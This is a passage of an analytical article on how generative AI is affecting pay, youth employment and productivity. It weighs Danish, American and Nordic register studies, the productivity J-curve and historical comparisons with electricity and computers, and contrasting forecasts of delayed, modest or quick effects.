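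In the 2025 version, the economists attributed the lack of a pay effect to small time savings and to how little of the gain reached workers' pay. They estimated that 3–7% of it did, which with time savings of 2.8% implies a pay rise of at most 0.2%. In 2026 they put more weight on employers absorbing the technology through new tasks, and they added findings on occupational switching and young workers. They also compare the present with the early years of computing, when firms invested heavily before results appeared in the statistics. The change of title therefore reflects a new interpretation more than new evidence on pay.

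### What the comparison could miss

Workers choose whether to use chatbots, and ambitious people may both use them and win promotions. That would push the estimated effect on pay upwards, so it cannot easily explain why the study finds no gain, but it could hide a loss if chatbots lowered the pay of people who were otherwise likely to get raises. Humlum and Vestergaard repeated the analysis using only the differences in use that come from employers' policies, and again found no effect. This reduces self-selection bias but does not remove it, because more productive firms are more likely to encourage chatbots.

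A more serious objection, made in a ProMarket article, is that the Danish design misses effects that users and non-users share. If chatbots made clients less willing to pay for marketing copy, every copywriter's pay might fall by 5%, and comparing copywriters who use chatbots with those who don't would show no effect. Economists call this shared effect the "missing intercept".

Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to doubt that chatbots have affected non-users. The 11 occupations they study accounted for a stable share of about 20% of all Danish hours and earnings before and after ChatGPT. Non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use fared like non-users elsewhere. In their model of the labour market, adoption affects other workers only through its effects on adopters, so if adopters are unaffected, there can be little effect on anyone else. Finally, almost no non-users think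 chatbots have affected their pay.

The stable share is useful evidence against a large shared effect, but it is a coarse measure. If employment in these occupations fell by 2% and nothing else changed, their share would fall only from 20% to 19.7%. The model does not cover employers who cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do later, and Humlum and Vestergaard recognise that such anticipation would bias their estimates towards zero. Non-users' opinions are the weakest of the replies, because few people can know what they would have earned if chatbots did not exist.

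One American study found that pay rose across exposed occupations, an effect that a comparison within occupations would miss. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, used household survey data to estimate a gain of $89 a week, in 2010 prices, with almost no change in unemployment. But in April 2024 the survey changed how it records very high earnings, replacing a fixed ceiling with the average of the top 3%. This could raise measured pay most in well-paid occupations, which tend to be the exposed ones, and much of the increase appears in 2024 and 2025.

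The Danish worker sample has another gap. Everyone in it held a job in an exposed occupation in mid-2024, so it excludes anyone who had lost such a job and not found another. To cover these people, the economists also followed everyone employed at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT, whether or not they stayed. Their hours changed in the same way whether or not their original workplace encouraged chatbot use. The results still cover only 11 occupations, so they are not direct evidence about the rest of the workforce.

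The most obvious limitation is that the March 2026 paper still relies on a survey from late 2024. At that time, most workers used chatbots to answer questions and draft text, and agents that carry out long tasks on their own were not yet common. Use has also spread since then. According to Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026), one in five Danish employees now uses AI daily, compared with 16% of workers in the 11 highly exposed occupations in late 2024. The Ipsos poll is not linked to pay records.

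### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the American payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure score. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others (89% of its starting level rather than 110%).

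The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has kept widening, mainly because firms hire fewer young people. More experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%. Base pay has changed little.

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors present these as descriptive facts and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that the estimates have become more sensitive to method when they account for changes in each firm's overall hiring. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and the declines are concentrated in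 occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

Young people's employment also fell in several of the Danish occupations, including software development, law and marketing. Across all 11 occupations, the share of workers aged 22–25 dropped by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of about 8% between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard found no steeper fall at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and their estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point.

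About 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, so encouragement could account for at most 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points of the decline. Humlum and Vestergaard call this a small fraction, but it is nearly a quarter of the 0.6-point decline. The result is good evidence that firms adopting chatbots do not account for most of the Danish decline. It is weaker evidence that AI has no effect, because an employer can stop recruiting graduates in expectation of better AI without encouraging anyone to use a chatbot today. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that anticipation, self-selection and poor measurement of adoption complicate all comparisons of adopting and non-adopting firms.

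By contrast, ProMarket reports that a study of American firms by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI. The study used résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers, and counted firms as adopters if they advertised for generative AI skills. A company that recruits specialists to build AI into its operations has probably gone further than one that tells its staff to try ChatGPT, so the Danish and American results may reflect different kinds of adoption.

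### Other Nordic registers

Swedish records resemble the American pattern more closely. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) found that the age mix within employers shifted after generative AI arrived, without a matching fall in total demand for labour. By early 2025, employment of 22–25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of people over 50 had risen by 1.3%.

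In *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (2026), Kauhanen and Rouvinen repeated the main American analyses with data on Finland's whole population. They found no systematic displacement of young people and attribute the changes in employment to demographic shifts. Their earlier study, *The Effects of Generative AI Are Not Yet Visible* (2024), found faster earnings growth in occupations exposed to AI but no difference in employment.

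The Swedish and Danish findings are compatible because they are based on different comparisons. Lodefalk and his coauthors compare more and less exposed occupations within the same employer, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard compare employers that encourage chatbot use with those that don't. If Nordic employers in general have become slower to hire young people into exposed jobs, only the first comparison will show a decline. Employers could be hiring more slowly because they expect AI to take over junior work, or because the market for those occupations is weak for reasons that have little to do with AI.

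## Whether the effects are small or only slow to appear

The Danish pay records end two years after ChatGPT's release, which may be too soon to judge. Economists who expect large effects later usually treat generative AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or computing. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) defines such technologies as ones that spread throughout the economy, improve over time and lead to complementary inventions. Fortune (2025) reports that Federal Reserve economists find the case for counting generative AI among them "compelling", because the models keep improving and have already prompted other innovations. They saw much less evidence that many companies were using it.

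The diffusion lag is the delay between a technology's arrival and its measurable effect on the economy. The argument that generative AI is now in such a lag relies mainly on the history of electricity and computers.

### Electricity and computers

The economic historian Paul David made the argument in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. David reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half.

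Factories also had to change their layout. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the floors around the engine. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor changed little else. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. Few owners wanted to scrap a working plant to do this.

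*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David linked about half of the acceleration to electric motors. Much of the surge therefore had other causes, even though electrification is the standard example of a technology whose effects were slow to appear.

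David was responding to a puzzle about computers that the economist Robert Solow (1987) had described in *We'd better watch out*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The gains do seem to have come later. According to Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, American output per hour grew by 21% between 1980 and 1995, or about 1.3% a year, and by 85% between 1995 and 2025, or about 2.1% a year. Earlier research links much of the American lead over Europe to computing and communications technology.

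This precedent does not extend to Europe, where firms could buy the same computers but growth in output per hour fell from about 1.8% a year before 1995 to 0.9% afterwards. A productivity surge may therefore follow a lag in some places but not others.

Some explanations of Solow's puzzle don't involve a lag. One, reviewed in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999), is that computers made up a small share of the economy and its capital stock, so they were not really everywhere. The same could be true of generative AI, which assists only 5–6% of American working hours.

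### How saved hours can disappear from the statistics

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain why official figures can miss early gains. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology also has to train its staff and redesign its procedures. This is an investment, like buying a machine, but national accounts measure it poorly. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms make these investments, and too high later, when the extra output is counted but the capital that produced it is not. The economists call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips or stays flat before it rises.

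Suppose an insurer's staff work 4,000 hours a week and settle one claim an hour. Generative AI then saves 3% of their time, or 120 hours a week. For two years the insurer uses all those hours to train staff and redesign how it handles claims. In the third year the staff return to claims full time, and the redesign raises their output by a further 5%.

| | Hours on claims | Hours on training and redesign | Claims settled | Claims per paid hour |
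|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 3,880 | 120 | 4,000 | 1.00 |
| Year 3 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,330 | 1.08 |

Measured productivity is flat for two years and then rises by 8%, although the staff were saving time from the start. If the redesign had needed 200 hours a week, output would have fallen before it rose. But productivity would also have been flat for the first two years if the training had been useless, so flat productivity is not evidence that a firm is investing successfully.

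For computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that true productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The gap was still growing more than three decades after the first PCs. To make these estimates, the researchers infer the value of intangible investments partly from stock prices, which also rise for other reasons.

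### Faster uptake than the computer

In 1984, three years after IBM released its first PC, 25% of American workers used a computer for their jobs. By late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, 27% used generative AI. Bick and colleagues first concluded that generative AI had spread at work as fast as the PC, but after correcting for question order, they concluded that it had spread faster. By August 2026, according to Harvard University's tracker, generative AI had reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time PCs took.

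The result depends on the start date chosen for each technology. Relying partly on ChatGPT's answers, the economists chose August 1981 for the PC, April 1995 for the internet (when the US National Science Foundation shut down its own network and let the internet carry commercial traffic) and November 2022 for generative AI. Counting the PC from 1977, when three popular home computers went on sale, would make generative AI's spread about four times as fast as the PC's. If generative AI were instead counted from June 2020, when OpenAI first let outside developers use GPT-3, its spread would be only about twice as fast.

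Cost matters too. Early PCs were expensive, so someone who bought one probably expected a lot from it, whereas people may try the free version of ChatGPT without expecting much. The difference in adoption was greatest outside work, where 34% of adults used generative AI in late 2024, compared with 5% who used a computer at home in 1984.

Fast uptake does not necessarily bring fast effects. A quarter of workers were using computers three years before Solow's remark, but American productivity growth only picked up around 1995, 14 years after the IBM PC. If every stage went three times as fast for generative AI, the equivalent pickup would come in mid-2027. But even if employees try a free product three times as fast, there is no reason to assume that firms will reorganise at the same pace.

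### Why Americans use it more than Europeans

If reorganisation holds back the effects, differences between countries should show it. For *Mind the Gap*, Bick and colleagues ran parallel online surveys in the United States and six European countries in mid-2025 and early 2026. In the second round, 43% of American workers used generative AI at work. The European average was 32%, ranging from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. The gap in hours was larger. Americans spent 5.2% of their working hours using generative AI, roughly double the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy.

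The economists split the gap in adoption into two parts:

A꜀ − A_US = (X꜀ − X_US)β_US + X꜀(β꜀ − β_US)

A is the adoption rate, X describes the workforce (education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size), and β measures how strongly each characteristic is associated with adoption. The first term on the right is the gap that would exist if Europeans used generative AI as much as Americans with the same characteristics. It accounts for 6.1 percentage points of the actual 10.9-point gap, or about 55%.

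Employer encouragement accounts for about 80% of the rest of the gap, according to *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, Raffaella Sadun's comments at the Brookings conference where the economists presented the paper. That brings the total explained to 91%, which fits the roughly 90% on the economists' slides. The paper gives 80% as encouragement's share of the whole gap, so little remains unexplained on either account.

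Among workers with no AI training or tools from their employer, 47% of those whose employer encouraged use had adopted generative AI, compared with 10% of the others. It is unclear how much of this gap encouragement caused. The figures are workers' own reports, and, as in Denmark, employers may have encouraged use after workers had already started.

Sadun asks whether European employers encourage AI less because labour law and regulation make it less worthwhile, or because they are slow to reorganise. Mert Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"*, also suggests regulation as a possible cause, citing a 20% fall in European firms' computing use relative to American firms after the EU's data protection law took effect. He also notes that Americans use generative AI more in their private lives (61%, against 43–55% in the European countries), a gap that encouragement at work is unlikely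 to explain fully.

Sadun also objects that surveys disagree about the size of the gap. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed senior executives, found that 78% of firms in the United States used some form of AI, compared with 71% in the United Kingdom, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The European Union's own survey puts the German figure at 26%. Bick and colleagues suggest that the executive survey includes too many large firms, and that asking executives about their personal use first may influence what they report about the firm.

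More than 80% of the firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. Executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. They therefore expected the effects to grow, but did not foresee a surge soon.

### Productivity in industries that use more AI

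*Mind the Gap* also offers the best evidence that gains may already be appearing. Across industries in 29 European countries, a 10-percentage-point higher share of firms using AI was associated with 2.2 to 5.2 percentage points more productivity growth between 2022 and 2024. In the United States, 10 points more adoption among workers was associated with 2.9 points more productivity growth between late 2022 and late 2025, relative to each industry's earlier trend. The economists found no clear link between adoption and employment.

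They do not claim that AI caused the faster growth. In Europe they found no such link for 2015–2019, which suggests that the industries now using AI were not already growing faster back then. But an industry that did well after 2022 for other reasons would also have had more money to spend on AI.

The American estimate also looks too large to be mostly an effect of AI. American users report saving 6.1% of their hours, so a rise in adoption of 10 percentage points should raise output by about 0.6%, roughly a fifth of the estimate. If the whole estimate were an effect of AI, adoption by 43% of workers would have raised productivity by more than 12% in under three years, about twice as much as American productivity grows in that time at its average rate since 1995.

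### The case for delay

On this reading, generative AI is following the path of electricity, and small effects are to be expected in its early years. Sadun argues that the wait could be longer than the standard J-curve suggests, because firms do not know in advance which tasks the technology suits, and experienced staff may resist changes that devalue their expertise. She expects a deeper dip, a sharper rise and larger differences between countries. The Danish finding that chatbots create new tasks and reorganise work fits this account.

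The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption. They argue that adoption can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change, however quickly the models improve. They note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. They also criticise the comparison with PCs for ignoring cost and hours of use.

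Later data have weakened the earlier figure, and after revisions Bick and colleagues put the range for late 2024 at 1–7% of working hours. The argument still holds, because hours per user have stayed flat since then.

### The case for modest effects

The economist Daron Acemoglu reaches a small number without assuming any delay. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he estimates the gain in productivity over ten years as the share of work that AI affects multiplied by the costs it saves:

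- About 19.9% of work, weighted by its value, is exposed to AI.
- Firms can profitably use AI for 23% of that within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all work.
- AI saves 27% of labour costs on those tasks. Labour makes up 57% of the total cost, so the saving is about 15.4%.
- The gain is 4.6% × 15.4% ≈ 0.7%, or less than 0.1% a year.

This method is useful because anyone who expects a large effect has to say which input is wrong. The 23% figure is the easiest to question, because it comes from a study of computer vision rather than language models. The calculation also leaves out new products and faster scientific research.

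The American surveys already suggest a gain of more than 0.7%. In August 2026, time savings came to 2.1% of all working hours, and multiplying by the same 57% gives a gain of up to 1.2%. But users save only about 5.5% of their hours, so even if every worker in the country used generative AI as today's users do, output would rise by about 3%. A much larger gain would require users to save more time, or firms to do things they could not do before.

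### The case for speed

The history of electricity may be a poor guide to how quickly AI's effects will appear, because factory owners had to replace buildings and machines, whereas a ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month. An AI agent can also use the software a firm already has. Demirer contrasts electricity, which firms had to install, with PCs and generative AI, which workers can adopt themselves. In the early 1980s, employees got PCs into offices by claiming them as "paperweights and office supplies".

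Generative AI also improves much faster than electric motors did. METR tracks the length of task that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. A model that can finish several days' work may save far more time than a chatbot that improves a draft, and its user needs less practice.

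These tasks are mostly in software and have answers that are easy to check, and someone has to check the work of a model that fails half the time. Users' average time savings also stayed flat up to May 2026, which is evidence against quick effects, but the survey is badly suited to detecting them. Its highest answer is "more than 4 hours" saved in a week, which the seven-country version counts as five hours even if an agent saved someone 20.

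The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, concluded in March 2026 that revised national data showed signs of productivity gains from AI, after previously finding none. National figures alone cannot show how much of any improvement comes from AI.

### What each reading predicts

The predictions below follow from the arguments, though their authors have not made all of them.

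| | Delayed effects | Modest effects | Quick effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per user | Flat, then rising as firms redesign jobs | Flat | Active hours may stay flat while hours saved rise sharply |
| Adoption within occupations | Rises slowly, led by employers that reorganise | Levels off once workers use it for the tasks where it pays | Rises quickly, unless a few people run agents that do the work of many |
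| Productivity | Flat or lower for years, then a surge | About 1% higher after a decade | Clearly higher within a few years |
| Pay | Little change until firms have reorganised | Little change | Changes soon, up or down depending on whether AI assists or replaces workers |

Pay and hours per user have been flat so far, but researchers cannot tell from this whether the effects are small or delayed, because both look much the same in the early years. Quick effects should be easier to confirm or rule out, but researchers would have to measure what AI agents do as well as how long people spend with chatbots.

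### What would count against a lag

Any null result can be explained by saying that the effects are slow to appear, and if factory electrification is the precedent, they could take about 40 years. This explanation is testable only because it also predicts that firms will invest in training and redesign in the meantime. If firms that adopt generative AI spend little time or money on either, there is no hidden investment to produce gains later. The evidence is mixed. *Mind the Gap* finds that 44% of American workers received no encouragement, tools or training from their employer, and that training was not associated with higher adoption after controlling for encouragement and tools.

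A stronger test would compare firms that redesigned jobs around generative AI in 2023 or 2024 with similar firms that only bought licences. If the first group had no advantage in output or pay by 2028, the argument that the effects are only delayed would be much weaker, because these firms should see gains first. It would also be weaker if people with three or four years' experience with the tools saved no more time than beginners, since that would suggest that learning by use adds little. A surge in national productivity would confirm the argument only if it were larger in the firms and industries that had reorganised.
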